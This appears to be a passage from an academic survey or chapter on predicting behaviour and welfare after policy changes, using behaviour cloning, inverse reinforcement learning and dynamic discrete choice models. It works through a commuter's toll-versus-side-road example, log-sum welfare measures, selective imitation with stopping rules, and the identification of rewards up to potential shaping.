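Every guarantee in this section compares the learner with the demonstrator in the environment where the demonstrator acted. The excess cost $J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)$ uses the same transition probabilities and costs for both policies, with the demonstrator's recorded policy as the standard to match.

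The quadratic bound still holds when a subsidy changes the costs but not the dynamics, because its proof works for any costs between 0 and 1 and cloning does not use the costs. A good clone will therefore do about as well under the new costs as the demonstrator's old policy would. But the demonstrator would no longer follow that policy. In the two-state engine problem, a perfect clone of the manager has no excess cost relative to the old policy but mispredicts how the manager responds to the subsidy.

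Even this limited guarantee no longer holds if the dynamics change. The analyst measured the clone's error rate in states that the demonstrator reached under the old transition probabilities, and the new probabilities may lead to states where the clone is much less accurate. The analyst could use DAgger to collect new answers from the demonstrator after the change, but would then be observing the new behaviour instead of predicting it.

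## Theory of predicting behaviour and welfare after a change

To predict behaviour after a change, an analyst has to work out a new policy for the agent. Consider a driver who chooses each morning between a highway with a toll of 1 and a free side road. Arriving on time is worth 2 to her and arriving late is worth nothing. She arrives on time with probability 0.9 by the highway and 0.5 by the side road. Each trip is a separate problem with no discounting, so the values of the two actions are

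$$Q(\text{highway}) = -1 + 0.9\times 2 = 0.8, \qquad Q(\text{side road}) = 0.5\times 2 = 1.0.$$

With Gumbel shocks of scale 1, she takes the highway with probability $1/(1+e^{0.2}) = 0.450$. The side road is better on average, but on 45 per cent of mornings something the analyst cannot see, such as an errand near a highway exit, makes the highway the better choice.

Suppose that roadworks cut the highway's chance of an on-time arrival to 0.5. The highway's value falls to 0, and the driver's highway share falls to 0.269. If the toll rises to 2 instead, the highway's value falls to −0.2 and the share to 0.231. A clone trained on the old trips, without the toll or the road conditions as inputs, predicts a highway share of 0.450 in both cases. A toll operator who relied on it would expect the higher toll to double revenue per morning from 0.450 to 0.900, but revenue would rise only to 0.463.

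### Solving the problem again

The correct forecasts come from a procedure that works for any Markov decision process:

1. Take the estimated reward $\hat r$, the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks.
2. Write the intervention as a new reward $r'=\hat r+\Delta$, new transition probabilities $P'$, or both.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equation with $r'$ and $P'$ in place of the originals.
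4. Apply the softmax rule to the new $Q$ values to get the action probabilities, and combine these with $P'$ to find how often the agent will reach each state.

For the driver, the toll rise is a $\Delta$ of −1 on the highway, and the roadworks change one entry of $P$ from 0.9 to 0.5. The third step takes one line of arithmetic because the trip ends on arrival. In a longer problem, $V$ appears on both sides of the equation. The analyst can guess $V$, substitute the guess into the right-hand side to get a new estimate, and repeat. Each pass multiplies the largest error by $\beta$ or less. With $\beta=0.9$, 44 passes bring the error below 1 per cent of its starting size, but with $\beta=0.99$ it can take 459. Rawat and Rust describe a faster method, policy iteration, which alternates between valuing a policy and improving it. It needs only a few rounds, but each requires solving as many linear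 equations as there are states.

The calculation uses the toll and the value of punctuality separately. An analyst who knew only that the highway was worth 0.8 in total could explain the old trips equally well but would not know how roadworks affect that figure. The next section discusses this problem of rival rewards.

The assumed distribution of the shocks also matters because, as *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out, the analyst uses it both to estimate the reward and to re-solve the problem. If an analyst assumes normal shocks with the same variance as the Gumbel ones and fits the share of 0.450 exactly, the forecast after the toll rise is 0.249 instead of 0.231. The difference is small here, but no number of trips at the old toll would show which forecast is right. The procedure also assumes that the intervention does not change the shocks, which may be false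 if roadworks bring dust and noise that the analyst does not measure.

### Logged transitions and new dynamics

Kang and colleagues' method for incentive changes needs no model of the dynamics because a log of transitions already contains random draws from the old $P$. To re-solve a problem after an incentive change, the analyst starts with a guess for $Q$ and computes a target for each recorded transition $(s,a,s')$:

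$$\hat r(s,a)+\Delta(s,a)+\beta\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')}.$$

The analyst then fits a new $Q$ to these targets and repeats the process until $Q$ converges. Averaging the targets over many transitions from the same state and action approximates the sum over $P(s'\mid s,a)$, so the analyst doesn't need an explicit model of $P$.

Suppose the log covers 1,000 of the driver's mornings. She took the highway on 450 and arrived on time on 405 of those, and she took the side road on 550 and arrived on time on 275 of those. To study the toll rise, the analyst charges every highway trip 2 instead of 1 and credits every on-time arrival with 2. The average payoff is then −0.2 for the highway and 1.0 for the side road, which gives the correct highway share of 0.231.

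The same method fails for the roadworks. No matter how the analyst edits the rewards, 90 per cent of the highway trips in the log still end on time. The analyst must get the new probability from another source, such as a traffic model or the record of similar roadworks. With that figure, the analyst can reuse the log by giving each on-time highway trip a weight of 0.5/0.9 and each late one a weight of 0.5/0.1. But the 45 late trips then count for as much in total as the 405 on-time ones, so the estimate becomes noisier. Reweighting also cannot produce outcomes that never happened under the old dynamics. If the roadworks divert traffic through a town that the driver has never crossed, the analyst needs a model to generate those trips.

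Even with the correct reward, an engineer who estimates the highway's new chance at 0.6 instead of 0.5 will predict a share of 0.310 instead of 0.269. Rawat and Rust consider building an accurate model of the environment from limited data a deep, unresolved problem.

The forecast also depends on the choice of offline algorithm. An algorithm that only maximises reward would have the driver take the side road every morning, before and after the toll rise. To predict a person's choices, the analyst has to keep the log-sum in the target and the scale of the shocks that came with the reward. Kang and colleagues suggest Conservative Q-Learning as one suitable algorithm. It lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the log, which helps a robot avoid untested manoeuvres but biases a forecast of human behaviour towards what people did before.

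### When the clone stays right

The softmax rule depends only on differences between $Q$ values within a state. A clone that matched the old policy therefore remains correct in any state where the change adds the same amount to the value of every action. If bad weather lowers the chance of an on-time arrival by 0.2 on both roads, the values become 0.4 and 0.6, but the highway share is still 0.450. The driver is worse off but behaves as before. Two changes can also cancel out. If the operator cut the toll to 0.2 during the roadworks, the highway's value would return to 0.8.

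In problems with several steps, an equal charge on every action in one state is not enough to keep behaviour the same, because it discourages earlier actions that lead to that state. The exact condition for an incentive change is that, for some function $c$ of the state,

$$\Delta(s,a)=c(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,c(s').$$

To see why, suppose that every $V(s)$ rises by $c(s)$. The future part of $Q(s,a)$ then rises by $\beta\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)c(s')$, which cancels the last term of $\Delta$. Every action in state $s$ therefore gains $c(s)$, and so does the log-sum, which matches the assumed rise in $V(s)$. This is potential shaping, and it preserves the policy only under the original $P$.

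The clone also predicts correctly until the driver hears of the roadworks, because until then she still takes the highway 45 per cent of the time. Rawat and Rust note that estimators without an explicit model of the transitions still depend on what people believe, because these estimators implicitly assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities.

A clone that takes the toll and road conditions as inputs can also learn the driver's response from varied records, like the clone trained on depots with different subsidies. From trips made under many tolls and road conditions, it could learn that the log-odds of choosing the highway are twice the difference in the chances of arriving on time, minus the toll. It would then predict 0.269 and 0.231. In a problem with several steps, the inputs would also have to describe what people expect later. A driver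 who can postpone a trip may respond more strongly to a one-day increase in the toll than to a permanent one, so today's toll alone is not enough to predict her choice.

Even if the records contain only one toll, an analyst who knows how strongly the driver responds to money can correct the clone by hand. Subtracting 1 from the clone's log-odds of −0.2 gives the right share after the toll rise. This works here, but not in the engine problem, because each of the driver's trips is a separate decision. For the roadworks, the analyst would have to subtract 0.8, but that figure depends on how much the driver values arriving on time, which records made under a single set of conditions do not reveal.

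### The log-sum as a measure of welfare

A forecast of the driver's behaviour does not show how much a change harms her. For that, economists use the quantity $V$ from the soft Bellman equation, which is the mean payoff of the best action once the shocks are included. As de Jong, Daly and colleagues (2005), in *The logsum as an evaluation measure*, explain, one converts it into money by dividing by the marginal utility of income $\alpha$, the gain in utility from one more unit of money:

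$$\text{consumer surplus} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)} + \text{constant}.$$

The constant is unknown because utility has no natural zero, but subtracting the value before a change from the value after it removes the constant. If price enters the reward linearly, $\alpha$ is minus the coefficient on price. For the driver, a toll of 1 lowers the reward by 1, so $\alpha$ is 1 and all amounts are in units of the original toll.

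Her log-sum is $\log(e^{0.8}+e^{1.0})=1.598$ before any change, 1.313 with the roadworks and 1.263 with the higher toll. She therefore loses 0.285 per morning from the roadworks and 0.335 from the toll rise, or about 1.42 and 1.67 euros if the original toll is 5 euros. The operator gains 0.013 from the higher toll, so the combined loss to driver and operator from the toll rise is 0.322, before counting any effects on other people.

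Daniel McFadden's bounds on the change in expected utility provide a simple check on such figures. In the version cited in *Welfare Analysis Using Logsum Differences vs. Rule of Half* (Ma, Kockelman and Fagnant, 2015), the change lies between two averages of the changes in the options' values, one weighted by the old choice probabilities and the other by the new ones. For the toll rise, the loss lies between 0.231 and 0.450. The upper limit is what the driver would lose if she never changed her habits. Her ability to switch roads reduces this loss by 0.115, which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of her old choice probabilities from her new ones. A clone that accurately reproduces her old choices therefore gives an upper limit on the harm from a price rise, even though it predicts her response wrongly.

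With more varied records, one can do better without inferring a reward. Each small increase in the toll costs the driver that increase multiplied by her current highway share, so her total loss is the area under her demand curve:

$$\int_1^2 \frac{dx}{1+e^{x-0.8}} = 0.335.$$

An analyst who had observed the driver's share at every toll between 1 and 2 could calculate this area directly. Rawat and Rust treat reduced-form models as unable to assess welfare. That is too strong for a price change like this one, but it fits the roadworks better, because no price changes there. To measure the loss from the roadworks in money, the analyst must know that a fall of 0.4 in the chance of arriving on time is as bad for the driver as a charge of 0.8.

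Transport planners usually approximate the area with the rule of a half, which multiplies the change in cost by the average of the demand before and after. For the toll rise this gives 0.341, close to the true 0.335. The rule treats demand as a straight line, so it can be inaccurate when demand is strongly curved. Ma and colleagues calculated the benefits of a faster bus for 1,000 travellers whose trip took 18 minutes by bus and 10 by car. When they cut the bus time to 10 minutes, the rule gave a benefit of about $407 a day and the log-sum about $228. Few travellers use the bus until it is almost as fast as the car, so a straight line overstates how many benefit from the earlier improvements. The rule also requires the demand after the change, so planners still have to forecast behaviour.

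The log-sum formula assumes that the marginal utility of income stays constant over the range of the change. De Jong and colleagues consider it adequate when the gain or loss is small relative to a person's income. For larger changes, they recommend measures based on how much money would leave the person as well off as before, but these measures are harder to compute.

People may also overlook some of their options. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, ask whether one can determine the welfare effect of a price change without data on which options each consumer considered. A low share for a product may mean that people dislike it or that they have never heard of it, and a price rise harms only those who would have considered buying it. Suppose that the highway share of 0.450 came from a population in which 60 per cent of drivers consider the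 highway and three quarters of those take it. The average loss from the toll rise would then be 0.386 instead of 0.335. One cannot tell from a single observed share whether this is the case or whether all drivers consider the highway. The area under an observed demand curve still gives the right average loss if the toll does not affect who considers the highway, because drivers who never consider it add nothing to either the demand or the loss.

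### Whether the random term counts

The log-sum counts the shocks as part of the driver's welfare, which is right if they are real payoffs, as in a DDC model, but not if they are errors. The choice probabilities do not determine which they are. De Jong and colleagues mention that utility may look random because consumers make mistakes.

*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) studies people who measure the utility of each option with a random error and then choose the option that seems best. These people's welfare depends on the actual utility of what they choose, so the analyst should average the $Q$ values, weighted by the choice probabilities, and leave out the shocks. The table applies both interpretations to the driver, with welfare changes in units of the original toll.

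| Change | Highway share | Welfare change if shocks are real benefits | Welfare change if shocks are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 0.269 | −0.285 | −0.179 |
| Toll rises to 2 | 0.231 | −0.335 | −0.188 |
| Highway closes | 0 | −0.598 | +0.090 |
| An identical second side road opens | 0.290 | +0.438 | +0.032 |

The driver behaves the same way under either interpretation, but the estimated harm from the toll differs by almost half and the effect of closing the highway changes sign. Closing it helps her if her highway trips are mistakes, because it prevents them, but harms her if she makes them for errands or other good reasons. The second side road shows that the log-sum can overvalue an added option. The road has the same toll and the same chance of arriving on time as the existing one, yet adding it raises her estimated welfare by almost half a toll because it comes with its own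 independent shock. This would make sense if the new road passed different shops, but not if it ran parallel to the first a few metres away.

The entropy interpretation used in IRL gives the same totals as the DDC interpretation, but the totals mean something different. The log-sum is the average $Q$ value plus the entropy of the policy. The driver loses 0.285 from the roadworks, of which 0.179 comes from lower average $Q$ values and 0.106 from lower entropy. If entropy represents a literal taste for randomness, the 0.106 is pleasure she loses because her choices have become more predictable, and it is hard to see why a transport ministry should compensate her for that. In the DDC interpretation, the 0.106 is the value of errands and other unseen benefits that she gives up. If entropy is only the analyst's device for choosing among policies that fit the data, it does not belong in a welfare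 calculation.

Rawat and Rust discuss another interpretation, which Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay proposed in 2015. In Matějka and McKay's model, people must spend effort to learn about their options, entropy measures that effort, and the best way of gathering information leads to softmax choice probabilities. Choices are therefore random because people sensibly limit how much attention they give to their options. The model covers a single decision, and extending it to a sequence would require tracking what the person has learned so far.

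Manski and Sheshinski conclude that a planner who wants to improve on free choice must know the distribution of people's errors as well as their preferences, and that this knowledge is rarely available. If the shocks are mistakes, closing the highway helps the driver in the example because arriving on time is worth only 2 to her. A driver who valued it at 4 would lose 0.387 under the same interpretation, so the best policy depends on how many drivers of each kind there are. Greater rationality does not always favour wider choice, since in one of their numerical examples the best set of options does not grow steadily as people make smaller errors.

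They also restate a result from Manski's earlier work that shows how little one can say about welfare without assumptions about rationality. Suppose only arriving on time matters, and a planner knows only that 90 per cent of drivers would be on time if everyone took the highway and 50 per cent if everyone took the side road. If the drivers choose for themselves, the proportion who arrive on time could be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent, depending on how well they choose. If both figures are 50 per cent, as during the roadworks, the proportion could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent.

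In problems with several steps, the interpretation of random choice can affect behaviour as well as welfare. Rawat and Rust note that Bayesian IRL, a method from 2007, treats random choice as error and applies the softmax rule to the $Q$ values of ordinary dynamic programming. Such an agent plans as though she will make all her later choices without error. A DDC agent expects future shocks and values having options open when they arrive. The two agents can therefore respond differently to a change that removes a future option, so analysts may be able to use such a change to tell them apart.

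### Selective imitation

Re-solving the problem always produces an answer, whether or not the assumptions behind the reward are true. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, take a different approach to changed dynamics, in which the learner may stop when its demonstrations no longer determine what to do. They assume neither that the expert is optimal nor that anyone knows the reward. Their learner has two sets of records:

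- demonstrations from the training environment, with both states and actions;
- trajectories of the same expert in the new environment, with states but no actions.

Dashcam footage from an unfamiliar city is an example of the second kind of record, since it shows where experienced drivers go but not how they steer. The two environments have the same states, actions, costs and task length. Their dynamics can differ in any way, but the expert must follow the same policy in both. The main results also require the set of candidate policies $\Pi$ to contain that policy.

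For deterministic policies, Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows:

1. Keep every candidate policy that agrees with all the recorded actions, and choose any one of them as the base policy.
2. Use the trajectories from the new environment to select a small group of the remaining candidates as validators.
3. Run the base policy, and stop at the first state where any validator would choose a different action.

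The expert's policy is one of the remaining candidates, but the learner has not identified which one. The validators must therefore stop the learner before the base policy departs from any candidate that might be the expert's. Using all the candidates as validators would achieve this, but the learner would stop far too often.

Goel and colleagues use an imagined game to show that a few validators are enough. A challenger picks a candidate at random from some distribution, and the learner draws $K$ validators from the same distribution. By symmetry, the chance that the challenger's candidate is the first of the $K+1$ policies to disagree with the base policy is at most $1/(K+1)$. By the minimax theorem, the order of play does not matter in such a game, so there is a single way of drawing validators that works against every candidate. The number of validators required depends on the acceptable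 failure rate, but not on the length of the task or the number of candidates.

The guarantee is that the learner rarely stops in the training environment and that, in the new environment, it incurs little more cost than the expert would up to the point where it stops. With $n$ trajectories of each kind, the stopping rate and the excess cost (as a fraction of an episode's maximum cost) both shrink roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$.

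This is slower than the $1/n$ rate that Foster and colleagues proved for an unchanged environment. For a rule covering 20 states and two actions, with 58,000 trajectories of each kind and 95 per cent confidence, Goel and colleagues' theorem limits the stopping rate to about 7 per cent and the excess cost to about 28 per cent of the maximum. Foster and colleagues' bound on the excess cost is about 0.24 per cent for the same number of demonstrations in an unchanged environment.

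When the expert chooses at random, a single disagreement between policies means little. SeqRejectron instead adds up the squared Hellinger distance between each validator's action probabilities and those of the base policy, and stops when any validator's total passes a threshold. For example, policies that take the highway with probabilities 0.450 and 0.269 add only 0.018 to the total per trip, so reaching a threshold of 2 would take 111 trips. Random experts also require more data. Goel and colleagues prove that even in a one-step problem, the number of demonstrations must grow at least as fast as $1/\epsilon^3$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted stopping rate and excess cost.

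The basic guarantee ignores all costs after the learner stops, so a learner can stop at the right moment and still be in an unsafe place. Goel and colleagues therefore also consider handing control to the expert, and bound the extra cost of the whole episode compared with letting the expert act throughout. This bound rules out a learner that often reaches a state from which the expert cannot recover and then hands over control.

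They tested the idea on a simulated lunar lander, with 30 trajectories of each kind in each of 20 trials. The training environment had no wind, while the new one had wind from one side and a stronger initial push. As they raised the threshold, handovers quickly became very rare in the training environment but declined much more slowly in the windy one. With a threshold of 2, the learner reliably detected the change. They selected the validators with a heuristic to keep the computation manageable, so their theorem does not strictly cover the experiment.

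There is no general limit on how often the learner will stop in the new environment. If every state there is unfamiliar, it may stop at once on every run, which satisfies the guarantee without getting any of the task done. Goel and colleagues can bound the stopping rate only when the change in the environment is limited.

Selective imitation also cannot forecast the effect of an untried intervention, because it requires trajectories from after the change. It does not cover an incentive change such as the toll rise, since the two environments must have the same costs. For the roadworks, the outcome depends on what the analyst includes in the state. If the state records whether there are roadworks, none of the old trips includes a state with roadworks. Candidates that agree on all the old trips can then disagree about the new ones, and the learner can stop.

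If the state omits the roadworks, every morning matches a state the learner has already seen, and its highway share stays at 0.450. The guarantee no longer applies, because the driver now follows a different policy in the same recorded state. Goel and colleagues extend their results to deterministic experts who behave differently in the two environments, but the bound is useful only if a single candidate policy closely matches both behaviours. No candidate can do so here, because the driver changed her choice in response to the roadworks, which the state omits.

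## Theory of when choices determine the prediction

The driver's choices depend on two payoffs: −1 from the highway itself, because of the toll, and 2 from arriving on time. An analyst observes only her highway share of 0.450. Many other pairs of payoffs produce the same share, and some of them give very different forecasts of her choices once the roadworks begin. But all the pairs with this share give the same forecast for a higher toll, so an analyst can sometimes predict correctly without knowing the true pair.

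### What choices reveal

Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. For any two actions in the same state, $V(s)$ cancels:

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a'\mid s)=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a').$$

Economists call this step the Hotz–Miller inversion, after Hotz and Miller, who showed in 1993 that a similar inversion works for other shock distributions. The driver's log-odds of taking the highway are −0.2, so the highway is worth 0.2 less to her than the side road. Her choices do not reveal the level of either value, or how much of each comes from the road rather than from what happens afterwards.

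To see what this leaves open, substitute the definition of $Q$ and solve for the reward:

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

With unlimited records and a known discount factor, the analyst knows everything on the right except $V$. There are $|S||A|$ rewards to find but only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent choice probabilities, which leaves $|S|$ unknowns, one for each state.

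Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that these unknowns are completely free. Pick any function $v$ of the state and put it in place of $V$ in the last equation to get a reward $r_v$. An agent with this reward who values states according to $v$ has

$$Q(s,a)=r_v(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s).$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so the log-sum of these values is $v(s)$. Therefore $v$ is the only solution of the soft Bellman equation, and the softmax rule returns the observed policy $\pi$. A reward fits perfectly if and only if it has this form for some $v$.

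Two such rewards, with value functions $v$ and $v+c$, differ by

$$c(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,c(s').$$

This expression is potential shaping, which also describes the incentive changes that do not alter behaviour. It adds $c(s)$ to the reward for being in state $s$ and subtracts the expected discounted value of $c$ in the next state.

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. Their version adds $c(s)$ to the reward and subtracts $\beta c(s')$, where $s'$ is the state that actually followed, and it preserves the policy under any dynamics. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the subtracted term is instead an average of $\beta c(s')$ over the old transition probabilities. When those probabilities change, the added and subtracted amounts no longer cancel, and rewards that were equivalent start to give different forecasts.

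### Three drivers with the same record

Suppose the analyst knows that the side road has no payoff of its own and that arriving late is worth nothing. If the highway's own payoff is $h$ and arriving on time is worth $p$, the highway's advantage is $h+0.9p-0.5p$. Every pair $(h,p)$ with $h+0.4p=-0.2$ therefore fits the records. The table compares three of these pairs and gives welfare as the log-sum, in units of the original toll.

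| Driver | $h$ | $p$ | Share before | Share with roadworks | Welfare change from roadworks | Share with toll of 2 | Welfare change from toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values punctuality | −1 | 2 | 0.450 | 0.269 | −0.285 | 0.231 | −0.335 |
| Indifferent to punctuality | −0.2 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.231 | −0.335 |
| Prefers to be late | 0.2 | −1 | 0.450 | 0.550 | +0.200 | 0.231 | −0.335 |

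The indifferent driver enjoys the highway enough to make up for most of the toll. The driver who prefers to be late enjoys it even more but dislikes its reliability. That preference is odd, but it is consistent with the original records.

The roadworks leave the two roads equally reliable, so the highway's advantage becomes $h$, which differs between the drivers. The higher toll lowers the advantage from −0.2 to −1.2 for all three. An analyst who picked the wrong driver would still forecast the toll operator's revenue correctly but could predict that roadworks would attract traffic.

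These rewards differ by potential shaping. Raising the potential of an on-time arrival by $k$ adds $k$ to $p$ and subtracts $0.9k$ from the highway's payoff and $0.5k$ from the side road's. Giving the start of the trip a potential of $0.5k$ then returns the side road's payoff to zero and leaves the highway's payoff $0.4k$ below its original value. Setting $k=-2$ turns the first driver's reward into the second's, and $k=-3$ turns it into the third's.

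### The clone as a candidate reward

The simplest choice of $v$ is zero everywhere, which gives the reward $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. This log-policy reward fits any observed policy that gives every action positive probability. It also predicts that behaviour will stay the same under any new dynamics $P'$. To check this, try $V=0$ in the soft Bellman equation with $P'$:

$$\log\sum_a \exp\left(\log\pi(a\mid s)+\beta\sum_{s'}P'(s'\mid s,a)\cdot 0\right)=\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=0.$$

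So $V=0$ is still the solution, $Q(s,a)$ is still $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, and the softmax rule still returns $\pi$. All states have equal value under this reward, so the agent's choice of action doesn't depend on where the action leads.

One admissible reward, the log-policy reward, therefore implies the same forecast as the clone. For the driver, this reward is −0.798 for the highway and −0.598 for the side road. Adding 0.598 to both gives the indifferent driver in the table, whose highway share stays at 0.450 when the roadworks begin. In the engine problem, the log-policy reward also gives the same wrong forecast as the clone when new engines start to wear out faster.

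The correspondence also holds for estimation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that fitting a policy by maximum likelihood is exactly equivalent, even in a finite sample, to a standard form of IRL in which the candidate rewards are the logarithms of the candidate policies, multiplied by the scale of the noise. An IRL program that searches an unrestricted set of rewards can therefore return a reward that only restates the cloned policy. To predict behaviour better than the clone after the dynamics change, it needs further information or assumptions.

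### Payments of a known size

The three drivers agree about the toll because shaping cancels out of any known payment when the dynamics stay the same. Let $r$ be the true reward and let $r'$ be a rival that differs from it by shaping with $c$. Add a payment $\Delta(s,a)$ to both, and let $V_\Delta$ and $Q_\Delta$ be the solution for $r+\Delta$. For the rival, try the value function $V_\Delta+c$:

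$$r'(s,a)+\Delta(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[V_\Delta(s')+c(s')\right]=Q_\Delta(s,a)+c(s).$$

The terms in $c(s')$ cancel. Every action in state $s$ gains the same amount $c(s)$, so the log-sum also rises by $c(s)$, which confirms the guess. The choice probabilities are therefore the same as under the true reward. The value under the rival is $V+c$ before the payment and $V_\Delta+c$ after it, so the estimated welfare change is $V_\Delta-V$ under both.

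*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) explains the result through lifetime payoffs. Choices reveal the difference in total discounted payoff between always taking one action and always taking another. Shaping adds $c(s)$ to both totals, so the difference stays the same. A known payment changes the difference by an amount the analyst can calculate without knowing the underlying payoffs.

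Even the log-policy reward can therefore predict the effect of a subsidy. In the engine problem, it assigns −0.55 to keeping a worn engine and −0.87 to replacing it, and −0.07 to keeping a good engine and −2.73 to replacing it. These numbers do not resemble the true costs, but adding the subsidy of 1 to both replacement figures and solving the soft Bellman equation gives the correct replacement rate of 55 per cent. Adding the subsidy directly to the clone's log-odds gives an incorrect rate.

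A clone therefore offers a principled way to predict the effect of new monetary incentives, contrary to what Kang and colleagues argue, as long as the analyst also knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the value of money to the agent. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) similarly gives a tax on financial trades as a case where one must know investors' preferences. But if the tax adds a known cost to each trade and market prices keep the same dynamics, any admissible reward gives the right response. The paper's argument does apply if traders' reactions change how prices move, since the dynamics then change as well.

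The analyst must be able to state the payment without using the estimated reward. Suppose the operator halves the highway toll. Adding 0.5 to the highway's payoff gives a share of 0.574 for all three drivers. If the analyst instead halves the estimated payoff $h$, the forecasts are 0.574, 0.475 and 0.426. For the driver who prefers to be late, $h$ is positive, so halving it lowers the payoff and turns the discount into a penalty.

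### Other changes

Kalouptsidi and colleagues worked out which forecasts of behaviour are the same for every reward that fits the observed choices. The table lists their main results for behaviour. The welfare column comes from applying the shaping argument to the same changes, with no further assumptions about the form of the reward.

| Change | Do choices determine the new behaviour? | Do they determine the welfare change? |
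|---|---|---|
| Add known amounts to payoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Remove an action and leave the others as they were | Yes | Yes |
| Multiply all payoffs by one factor | Yes | No |
| Multiply the payoffs of different actions by different factors | No | No |
| Add an action | Only if it is a suitable mixture of existing actions | Yes, under the same condition |
| Give one group another group's payoffs for every action | Only if the two groups' dynamics meet a strict condition | No |
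| Change the dynamics | Only under a strict condition | No |

Closing the highway removes an action. All three drivers then lose 0.598, the value of having an option that is chosen with log-odds of −0.2. Removing an action can also remove states, for example when the state records last period's action. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the new behaviour is still determined in a common case of this kind, where the agent's actions don't affect how the other state variables evolve.

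An added action could be a third road with half the highway's own payoff and a 0.7 chance of an on-time arrival, halfway between the other two. Its advantage over the side road is $0.5h+0.2p$, which is −0.1 for every driver who fits the records, so all of them would take it 33 per cent of the time. If the new road had the same 0.7 chance but no payoff of its own, its advantage would be $0.2p$, and the forecasts would differ from driver to driver.

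For a dynamics change, forecasts agree only if every shaping term under the old probabilities is also a shaping term under the new ones. In matrix form, let $P_a$ hold the transition probabilities for action $a$, and let $J$ be any action chosen for comparison. Kalouptsidi and colleagues' condition is that

$$(I-\beta P_a)(I-\beta P_J)^{-1}$$

must stay the same for every action. Most changes fail it. An exception is the bad weather that lowers the driver's chance of arriving on time by 0.2 on both roads, which leaves her highway share at 0.450. The welfare change is $-0.2p$, however, which is −0.4 for the driver who values punctuality, zero for the indifferent driver and +0.2 for the one who prefers to be late. Correctly predicting behaviour is therefore not enough to predict welfare.

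Assumptions about the form of the reward can make more forecasts reliable. Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider firms whose payoff is an operating profit that the analyst can measure, plus unknown costs of entering, staying and leaving. If demand becomes more volatile, only the measured part of the payoff is affected. Every reward that fits the observed choices then gives the same forecast of the firms' response and the welfare effect, even though the dynamics of demand have changed. Many applied studies analyse changes of this kind, so their forecasts do not depend on the arbitrary part of the estimated reward, provided that the assumed form is correct.

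### Anchor actions

The usual way to choose among rival rewards is to assume that one action's payoff is known in every state. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar set out this approach in 2002, building on the inversion by Hotz and Miller. Let $J$ be the anchor action and $g(s)$ its assumed payoff. Writing the equation for the reward at $a=J$ and rearranging gives

$$V(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,J)\,V(s')=g(s)-\log\pi(J\mid s).$$

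The system has one equation for each unknown value, and it has exactly one solution because $\beta$ is below 1. Substituting $V$ into the earlier formula gives the rewards of all the other actions.

The anchor has to cover every state. The payoff of the driver's side road was known only at the start of the trip. This left the payoff for being on time unconstrained, so three drivers could fit the same record.

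Any other set of assumptions that determines the reward is equivalent to choosing some anchor payoff $g$. Every choice of $g$ fits the records equally well, so a wrong choice cannot be detected from them. An error in $g$ that is the same in every state harmlessly adds a constant to the reward, but an error that varies between states adds a shaping term to every action's reward.

Suppose the analyst in the engine problem anchors on keeping the engine and assumes that this costs nothing, overlooking the running cost of 1 for a worn engine. The equations imply that replacing a good engine costs 2.36 and replacing a worn one has a benefit of 1.21. This reward reproduces the manager's choices exactly and, as the proof requires, gives the correct prediction of 55 per cent after a subsidy of 1.

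The other forecasts are wrong. If the price of replacement falls by a third, the true rate again rises from 42 to 55 per cent. The analyst who applies the same percentage change to the estimated payoffs predicts a fall to 41 per cent, because this reduces the supposed benefit of replacing a worn engine. If new engines become worn with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2, the true rate falls to 28 per cent, but the analyst predicts a rise to 54 per cent because the mistaken model treats replacing a worn engine as a benefit in itself, and faster wear creates more opportunities to do it.

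Kalouptsidi and colleagues show the same effect in a simulated model of a firm that decides each period whether to operate. They estimate the model assuming, as is common, that a firm gets nothing for its assets when it leaves and has no fixed operating cost. Both assumptions are false in the simulation. The table gives results for a firm that is outside the market when demand is low. Before any subsidy, this firm enters 73.0 per cent of the time.

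| Model | Entry cost | Scrap value | Entry rate after a subsidy of 0.9 | Entry rate after a 10 per cent cut in entry cost | Welfare change from the 10 per cent cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 9 | 10 | 80.3% | 80.3% | +5.5 |
| Scrap value assumed zero | −0.5 | 0 | 80.3% | 72.5% | −0.3 |
| Fixed cost assumed zero | 113.5 | 120 | 80.3% | 99.8% | +89.8 |

The true entry cost is 9, so the two subsidies are the same policy described in two ways. If the analyst sets scrap value to zero, the estimated entry cost must be negative to explain why firms enter. A 10 per cent cut makes that cost less negative, which discourages entry. If the analyst sets fixed costs to zero instead, the estimated entry cost and scrap value are both huge, and the 10 per cent cut makes repeated entry and exit look profitable.

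Their study of American farmland uses real choices. Each year a landowner decides whether to plant crops, and the state includes the number of years since the field last had crops. The usual estimate assumes that leaving land out of crops has no switching cost. Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared it with an estimate that drops this assumption and uses resale prices to measure $V$, the quantity that cannot be inferred from choices.

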